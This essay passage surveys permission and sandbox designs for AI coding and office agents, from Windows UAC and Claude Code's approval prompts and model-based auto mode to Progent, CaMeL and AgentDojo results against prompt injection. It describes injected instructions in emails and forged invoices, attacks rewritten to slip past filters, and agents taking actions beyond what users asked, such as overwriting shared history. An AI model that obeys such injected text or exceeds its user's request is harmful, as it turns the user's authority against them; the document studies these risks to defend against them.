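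### Why Microsoft does not call UAC a boundary

Microsoft originally wanted UAC to form an impermeable barrier between ordinary programs and those with administrator rights. Russinovich, in *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control*, explains that it gave up this goal because a strict barrier would have made Windows harder to use and broken existing software. Malware already running under the user's account has several ways to exploit an approval:

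- If an installer has no digital signature, the prompt displays only its file name. Malware can replace the installer with a malicious one of the same name.
- The prompt doesn't list the code libraries a program will load. Malware can replace any that are in a folder the user may change.
- Programs with either token share the user's branch of the registry. Malware can register an extension there, and an approved program may load it when it displays a window for opening files.

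A user can therefore approve the program they meant to approve and still give administrator rights to other code. Malware without those rights can still reach the user's files, as it could under DropMyRights.

Russinovich describes the switch between tokens as a convenience. Without it, most people would have moved to a full administrator account and stayed there, and developers would have kept writing programs that needed one. UAC did well by this standard, since the number of programs and tasks that produced prompts fell by 78 percent. The prompts seem to have changed software more than they helped users decide.

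### Approving an agent's commands

Claude Code began with a similar arrangement. It could read files freely, but it asked before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Users approved about 93 percent of these requests, and Anthropic noticed within weeks that users were paying less attention to them.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent and reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval. People may have more reasons to reject a plan than to reject a single command, but the difference suggests that they don't simply agree to everything.

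Many users also avoid the prompts. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed Python or another language interpreter, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Anthropic's first response was a sandbox in which commands can change files in the working folder and connect to approved servers without the user's approval (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025). The user sees a prompt only when a command tries to go beyond those limits, and permission prompts fell by 84 percent.

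The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 percent of its work steps compared with about 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step to intervening when something goes wrong. The difference may also arise because people who trusted the agent from the start were more likely to keep using it. An interruption helps only if the user notices the problem before the harm is done, which Summer Yue could not do in time with OpenClaw.

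Survey evidence suggests that even careful developers can be inattentive to prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't.

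Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. Just under half said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Nearly all respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, which they regarded as low risk. However, an agent with read access can steal data if it can also send data out.

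### A model as the approver

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most prompts with a second language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

1. Claude Code allows actions that only read or search files, along with edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. For most other actions, including shell commands, the approving model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans toward blocking.
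3. If the quick decision is to block, the model considers the action again and reasons about it step by step.
4. If it still refuses, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code turns to the user.

The approving model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't read the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the files and web pages the agent has read, which might contain injected instructions. Google's check on new websites in Chrome uses a similar separation.

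Anthropic measured how often the model blocked harmless actions and how often it missed dangerous ones.

| Test | Quick decision only | Full process |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% wrongly blocked | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

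The second look prevents most needless refusals but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

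In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the model could also have seen what looked like consent. Auto mode is now designed never to approve certain actions, including sending secrets to outsiders. To take such an action, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

To compare the model with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, but that alone is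 unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because agents that ask less can work longer.

Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that safety systems had already flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose the mode themselves, and may have picked different modes for different kinds of work. In another test, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of the approving model's effect, because only 0.09 percent succeeded with that model switched off.

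Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### What the two kinds of prompt ask

A Windows prompt asks whether one program may have administrator rights. Someone who has just double-clicked an installer knows why the prompt appeared. These prompts are also meant to be rare. Hiskey wrote in *Reducing Elevation Prompts in RC1* that Microsoft expected many prompts while people set up a computer and few after the first days.

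A coding agent may ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the right answer depends on what the user wants done. If the user asked the agent to remove old test results, deleting the folder that holds them is correct, but deleting another folder by mistake can do serious damage. The command may look the same in both cases, so Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended.

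Many office workers cannot tell what a command does, even one that most programmers can read. One of Anthropic's examples is `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;`, which deletes every file in a folder and its subfolders whose name ends in `.tmp`.

Programmers often lack the information they need too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Vista's prompt had the same weakness when malware replaced an installer and the prompt still showed the installer's name. The 2026 paper found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not told them enough.

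People still approve actions they didn't request when prompts use plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts described each action in everyday words, including any recipient or amount of money. People who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6 percent of the excessive ones. About a third let the agent read private messages or recent bank transactions, neither of which the task required. Some approvals were probably deliberate, since 88 percent allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome.

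### Whether a sandbox improves the remaining prompts

A sandbox can make an agent's prompts more like the ones Microsoft wanted. Commands that stay inside it need no approval, so a prompt means the agent is trying to do something unusual. If a command tries to contact a new website, for example, the prompt can name the site, which is easier to judge than a line of code. People understood Microsoft's prompts much better after a redesign made the question clearer, and Anthropic's testers were most alert when they had seen few prompts.

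The 84 percent reduction is in the number of prompts, however, and doesn't show how well people answer the ones that remain. An agent that used to ask 100 times a day would still ask 16 times, far more than the two prompts per session that Windows users tolerated. Some of the remaining prompts are routine. Codex has to leave its sandbox to create a Git branch, and a developer who approves that every day may approve a more dangerous exception out of habit.

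Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. One group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the agent's excessive behavior than people who reviewed every action. The group had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an excessive action, they approved it 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent in the other group. The experiment did not test a sandbox, and a session of 18 actions is too short to test fatigue.

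A sandbox may make people less cautious. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82 percent of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. This greater willingness makes sense for an action whose effects stay inside the sandbox, but not for a request to leave it.

Designers can avoid some of these problems by asking the user about fewer exceptions. They can widen the sandbox to allow routine, harmless actions, and refuse the most dangerous ones outright, as NVIDIA recommends for changes to an agent's configuration files. For users who can't judge an exception, Anthropic prefers a fixed boundary such as Claude Cowork's virtual machine. The remaining prompts can then be about things the user knows, such as whether they meant the agent to delete a particular folder.

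## Deriving an agent's permissions from its task

The task a user gives an agent is a good guide to what the agent should be allowed to do. If software could work out from the request which files, accounts and actions the task requires, it could allow those, refuse the rest and rarely have to ask the user.

Browser developers could work out once, for everybody, which permissions a browser needs, as the Edge team did when it trimmed its sandbox's permissions. But an agent's needs change with each request and can extend to nearly anything its user can do.

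*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares agents with Android apps. An app's developer builds it for a fixed set of tasks and chooses its permissions to match, and anyone can examine the code to check whether the app needs those permissions. With agents, "there is no app developer and there is no app", only a request in ordinary language.

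In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. The system could clear the agent's memory, but the agent would lose what it had learned. The system could instead adjust the existing permissions, but by then the agent's memory contains text that strangers wrote.

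Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) state the goal formally in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. For a request *q*, let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions that fulfills it, including the details of each action. Any action outside *T*(*q*) exceeds the agent's proper authority. Ji and colleagues acknowledge, however, that often nobody knows *T*(*q*) in advance.

### The confused deputy

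An agent that goes beyond its task usually breaks no access rule, because it is using permissions it has. In computer security, a program that someone tricks into doing this is called a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in a 1988 essay about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run.

Hardy's compiler ran on a computer that many customers shared. It had permission to write in a system folder, where it kept statistics about its own use. The same folder held the billing records. Customers could tell the compiler which file to write debugging information to, and one customer chose the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler was allowed to write there, and the debugging information replaced the billing records.

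The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler could change it for its own work. The compiler used the same permission when it carried out the customer's request, and the operating system couldn't distinguish the two uses. The Internet Explorer broker had the same weakness, so it could be tricked into reading protected files for sandboxed code.

An agent that reads a stranger's message is in the same position as the compiler. It holds its user's authority, and the stranger's text can influence how it uses that authority. If the message leads the agent to forward the user's letters, the mail service receives a valid request from the user's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) therefore treats prompt injection as a way to get around authorization by using untrusted content to direct the user's authority.

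Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that carries its own access right. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a file name. A customer with no right to the billing records would have no capability for them to give. The compiler would use its own capability to write its statistics and the customer's to write the debugging output.

This remedy is harder to apply to an agent because a language model has no separate input for a stranger's text, and its next action may depend on everything it has read. The compiler received the customer's file name as a separate, labeled input, so its programmer could easily attach the right permission to it.

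### Polaris: opening a file as permission

In the mid-2000s, researchers at Hewlett-Packard's HP Labs used a similar idea to restrict ordinary Windows XP programs. A person who double-clicks a spreadsheet has already decided that Excel should have that file. Their system, Polaris, treated the double-click as permission, so the user didn't have to make a separate security decision. It opened the file in three steps:

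1. It copied the spreadsheet to a folder that a restricted Windows account could use.
2. It started a small program that kept the copy and the original the same.
3. It started Excel under the restricted account.

If the user then chose "Open" inside Excel, Polaris replaced Excel's file window with its own. A trusted process with access to all the user's files displayed the window and gave Excel only the file the user selected. Chromium's file picker works much the same way.

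Excel also needs its own program files, fonts and a place for temporary files, whichever spreadsheet the user opens. Polaris gave each program these resources when the user set up that program. Someone could therefore list a program's constant needs once, and the user's choices determined what else it could access as its needs changed.

A virus in the spreadsheet could damage that spreadsheet, but it couldn't read the user's other documents or put a program in the Startup folder. Because Excel worked on a copy, its access was also easy to withdraw. Once the synchronizing program stopped, Excel could no longer affect the original, and no permissions remained on the user's files. But Polaris did not limit network access, so a virus could still send the open spreadsheet to a stranger.

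Early users included 25 people at Hewlett-Packard. One executive used Polaris for several days without noticing it, and several users ran into viruses that did no harm outside the restricted account. The pilot was small and had no comparison group, but it suggests that tight restrictions don't have to be intrusive. Polaris had trouble with spreadsheets that referred to other spreadsheets, because the user had opened only one of them. Agents often have the same difficulty, since one document leads them to the next.

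### Whether a sentence can grant permission

A double-click identifies exactly one file, and the program that opens the file doesn't affect the choice. But an instruction typed to an agent may describe something without identifying it, in which case a person or program has to find what fits the description.

Some sentences are as exact as a double-click. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort requests into three groups by how much they leave to outside content:

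- **Fully specified:** the user states the action and its details, as in a request to change an address to one that the user types out.
- **Details open:** the user states the action, but the agent has to find something such as the amount or the recipient. An example is a request to pay the bill in a particular file.
- **Action open:** the user lets a document determine what to do, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list.

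They applied this classification to AgentDojo, a widely used test of how agents handle prompt injection. Of its 16 banking requests, 11 leave details open, 4 are fully specified and 1 leaves the action open. These requests were written for the benchmark, so the proportions may not match real use, but leaving details to an agent is natural because people often use one to avoid looking them up.

Agents are also easier to attack when the user's request leaves more unspecified. Ma and colleagues tested an agent running GPT-4o-mini with no added defense. A standard attack succeeded in 43.3 percent of cases where the request was fully specified, 63.9 percent where it left details open and 87.5 percent where it left the action open. The last group had only 24 cases, but the order was nearly always the same for the other undefended models.

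### "Pay the invoice Anna sent"

Suppose a user types this request to an agent that can access their mail and bank account. The request implies at least the following rights.

| Step | Right the agent needs | What the request leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Find the message | Search for mail from Anna | Which Anna, if the user knows two, and whether the message is really from her |
| Choose the invoice | Read her messages and attachments | Which invoice, if she sent several or later corrected one |
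| Find the payee and amount | Read the invoice, and perhaps open a link to it | Whether Anna is the payee or was forwarding a supplier's invoice |
| Check for an earlier payment | Read recent transactions | Whether the user has already paid some or all of it |
| Pay | Make one payment from one account | Which account to use, when to pay, and whether to accept a new account number |

The request doesn't imply permission to send mail, delete messages or make a second payment. A system could refuse those actions from the start, which would stop many injected instructions. It could also limit the mail search to one sender, though the delegated tokens that mail services issue seldom allow limits that narrow.

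The user hasn't supplied the payee or the amount. Both come from a document that somebody else wrote. If an attacker has sent a forged invoice in Anna's name, an agent can pay the attacker without exceeding any right in the table. A human bookkeeper faces the same risk, and may compare the account number with earlier invoices or telephone Anna. A permission system could build in the first check by allowing payments to accounts the user has paid before and asking the user about any others.

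### Progent: rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a list of rules between an agent and its tools. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, the details that the agent supplies with a call. One rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages, but only to the user. Ordinary software checks every call against the rules and blocks it if any rule forbids it or no rule allows it.

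A language model writes the first rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside. It can propose changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the rules change as follows:

1. The request mentions only one email, so the first rules allow only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes rules that allow the agent to read mail, look up the user's Slack name and post messages. These add to the agent's permissions, so they need approval.
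3. The agent finds the user's Slack name. The model proposes allowing posts only to that name. This removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model may ignore it. If it instead proposes a rule that allows the agent to send mail, the rule again needs approval.

Progent doesn't rely on the language model to recognize which changes add permissions. If *A*(*P*) is the set of all tool calls that the rules *P* allow, Progent accepts new rules *P*′ without approval only if

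*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether this holds for every possible tool call. The agent's permissions therefore can't grow without approval, even if an attacker controls every proposal. Christodorescu and colleagues call for rules like these, which let software calculate how a change affects an agent's overall privileges.

In the invoice example, the outcome depends on the initial rules. If they allow only reading Anna's mail, the agent needs approval to pay, and the user can check the payee and amount if the approval request includes them. But because the task includes the word "pay", the model might write initial rules that allow payment to any account. After the agent reads a forged invoice, the model could then propose restricting payments to the forger's account. Progent would apply that change without approval because it removes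 permissions. The solver can determine that the new rules allow less, but not whether the remaining account belongs to the right person.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL keeps strangers' text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its three main parts:

- The **planning model** reads the user's request and writes a short program that carries it out. It never reads mail, web pages or other outside content.
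- The **quarantined model** reads outside content and extracts information from it, such as an amount. It can't use any tools.
- The **interpreter** is ordinary software that runs the program and calls the tools.

For the invoice, a simplified plan might look like this:

```
invoice = find_invoice(sender="Anna")
details = extract(invoice, "account number and amount")
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
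```

Suppose the invoice contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no mail tool, and the plan contains no step for forwarding mail. The injected text can only change the account number or the amount that the quarantined model returns.

To limit that remaining risk, the interpreter tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these tags capabilities, but they differ from Hardy's. Anything the program calculates from tagged data keeps a record of where that data came from. Before each tool call, a security rule checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call.

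Someone still has to write a suitable rule. An example rule from Nikolaou and colleagues blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. This would stop the forged invoice but also the real one, because the payment details for both come from an email. A rule that accepts everything from Anna's address would allow the real invoice, but also a forged one sent by someone who had broken into her mailbox. A compromise is to ask the user only about payments to unfamiliar accounts.

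CaMeL applies each rule only when the program reaches the relevant call, so an agent may do a lot of work before a refusal stops it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, checks some rules against the whole plan before anything runs. If the plan could break a rule, CaMeLoT reports how, and the planning model tries to fix the plan. The check can reject safe plans because it simplifies loops and includes some sequences of steps that could never occur.

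Planning in advance works badly when the steps are in outside content, as with a to-do list in an email. It also requires the planning model to know what form each tool's output will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) notes that ordinary agents can work this out after seeing the output, whereas CaMeL's developers had to add it to the tool descriptions. The paper describes this as a modest amount of work, done once for each set of tools.

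Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planning model prepare branches for whatever the screen might show. The average plan contained 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for CaMeL's plans in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run didn't use. This design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models.

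The security rules that control CaMeL's data don't transfer easily either. A rule can check the recipient of a payment, but it can't determine from a click's screen coordinates alone whether the click might log in, delete a file or open a hostile website. An attacker who misleads the model that reads the screen can still make the agent take a harmful branch of an approved plan.

### How AgentDojo measures protection

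*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that measures both whether a defense stops prompt injection and whether the agent remains useful. The benchmark simulates office work, Slack, travel booking and banking, each with its own tools and made-up data. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker. Combining every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases.

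In each case, the attacker's instruction is in something the agent reads during its task. Once the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts and messages to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection could fool it too.

The Progent paper reports that the system reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The first set of rules accounted for most of the reduction, since attacks succeeded only 2.5 percent of the time even when those rules never changed. Only 6 percent of later changes to the rules added permissions.

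In the main test, however, Progent automatically approved every added permission, to imitate a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore had no effect on the 1.0 percent result, which depended on a language model writing good rules. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the rules, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer was security-conscious and would never allow payments to unspecified recipients. Many real users are less careful, as the approval rates for Claude Code's prompts show.

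CaMeL's developers report in their revised 2025 paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to an undefended agent's and says CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks.

A later comparison was much less favorable to CaMeL. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran both systems and their own, also called SecureClaw, on all the AgentDojo cases.

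| System in Ma and Schmid's tests | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed during an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 31.5% | 70.1% | 47.2% |
| Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% | 31.0% |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | 56.6% |

Ma and Schmid had to adapt the released versions of Progent and CaMeL to their test, and they have an interest in SecureClaw doing well. The choice of model may also matter, since Foerster and colleagues found that a stronger planning model substantially improved their version of CaMeL. The figures therefore don't show that CaMeL must cut an agent's usefulness by more than half. But Ma and colleagues, who tested five models, also found that CaMeL gave the best protection overall and reduced task completion the most on four of the models.

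Low attack success rates can also reflect the model rather than the defense. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3 percent of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defense. Ma and colleagues therefore had a program repeatedly rewrite the attacks based only on which ones had succeeded. Against a filter that looks for suspicious text, the success rate on GPT-4o-mini rose from zero to 28.0 percent. Against Progent, the rate was 7.7 percent, no higher than with the standard attack, because rewording an instruction helps it get past a filter but doesn't change which tool calls Progent's rules allow.

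### Errors in task-based permissions

A system that derives permissions from a request can allow too much or too little. In a separate test of Progent, with ten other simulated workplaces, 3.9 percent of attacks still succeeded. Most of these involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues thought even a person would have trouble telling them apart without knowing which tools to trust.

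Permissions that are too narrow can make an agent almost useless. Ma and colleagues also tested Progent on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended shopping, programming and everyday tasks. The GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46.7 percent of the tasks without a defense but only 6.7 percent with Progent, and attacks still succeeded in more than 12 percent of cases. Progent's good results on AgentDojo may therefore depend partly on requests that reveal most of what the agent needs.

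Another defense, ROPE, did much better on the same tasks. It allows a sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, only if it can trace the value back to the user. With ROPE, the agent completed 43.3 percent of the tasks, and about 3 percent of the rewritten attacks succeeded. Some of the researchers who ran the comparison also developed ROPE, so an independent test would be valuable. Still, the result suggests that tracking where information comes from need not reduce an agent's usefulness as much as it did in CaMeL's tests.

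SecureClaw is designed to prevent an agent's action from changing between approval and execution. In an example from its developers, Ma and Schmid, an agent proposes emailing a manager an invoice to approve. A separate program checks the complete request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice. The only component that can send email then confirms that the request hasn't changed since the check. If a hijacked agent has substituted another recipient, the component refuses to send the email. An overly broad rule could still approve the wrong recipient, and Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action their rules allow is what the user meant.

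Ji and colleagues partly avoid predicting each task's needs. Their system, SEAgent, labels tools and data sources with security attributes and applies fixed rules to how information flows between them. It can block an action or ask the user if, for instance, information from an untrusted source is about to reach a sensitive tool. No attacks succeeded in their tests, and the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without protection. However, someone still has to label the tools correctly, and the rules can't distinguish a forged invoice from a real one because both follow the same path.

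Permissions that are each appropriate can also be excessive in combination. For example, an agent allowed to pay any invoice under $100 without asking could pay a hundred of them. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on how agents get their authority and identified limits on combined actions as one of the main unsolved problems.

### Whether least privilege suits agents

Christodorescu and colleagues think agents need least privilege, even though agents lack the fixed program that made it practical for other software. They would not leave enforcement to the model, because an attacker can keep trying until the model makes a mistake. They consider it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to build provable defenses on a component this unpredictable.

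They also point out that agents often have good reason to follow instructions they find while working. An agent summarizing a GitLab issue may discover that it depends on another issue and decide to summarize both. Tool documentation is also outside text, and it is supposed to change what the agent does. A rule against following any outside text would make agents much less useful, so a system has to judge where an instruction came from and how far it changes the task.

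Anthropic puts more emphasis on what agents have in common with older software. It holds that existing tools can contain an agent's actions at the system level because the agent opens files, starts programs and connects to servers as other software does. Anthropic's own network filter failed while the established parts of its sandboxes held, which supports this view.

OpenAI says agent security is a different problem from application security. It rejected AppContainer for Codex, which offers some support for that view, but then built Codex's sandbox from features that had long been available to ordinary Windows applications.

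These positions conflict less than they seem to. In the invoice example, a sandbox can block the agent from the user's other files and from unknown servers, just as it would block a browser. But the real payment and the forged one use the same bank connection and the same kind of request. Telling them apart requires knowing what the user meant and whether the invoice is genuine, and a Windows access check covers neither.

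Saltzer and Schroeder's principle can apply to agents because it ties a program's privileges to its job, even if that job changes. But an agent's job begins with a request, and for many requests, nobody can list all the necessary privileges until the agent has read something that a stranger may have written.
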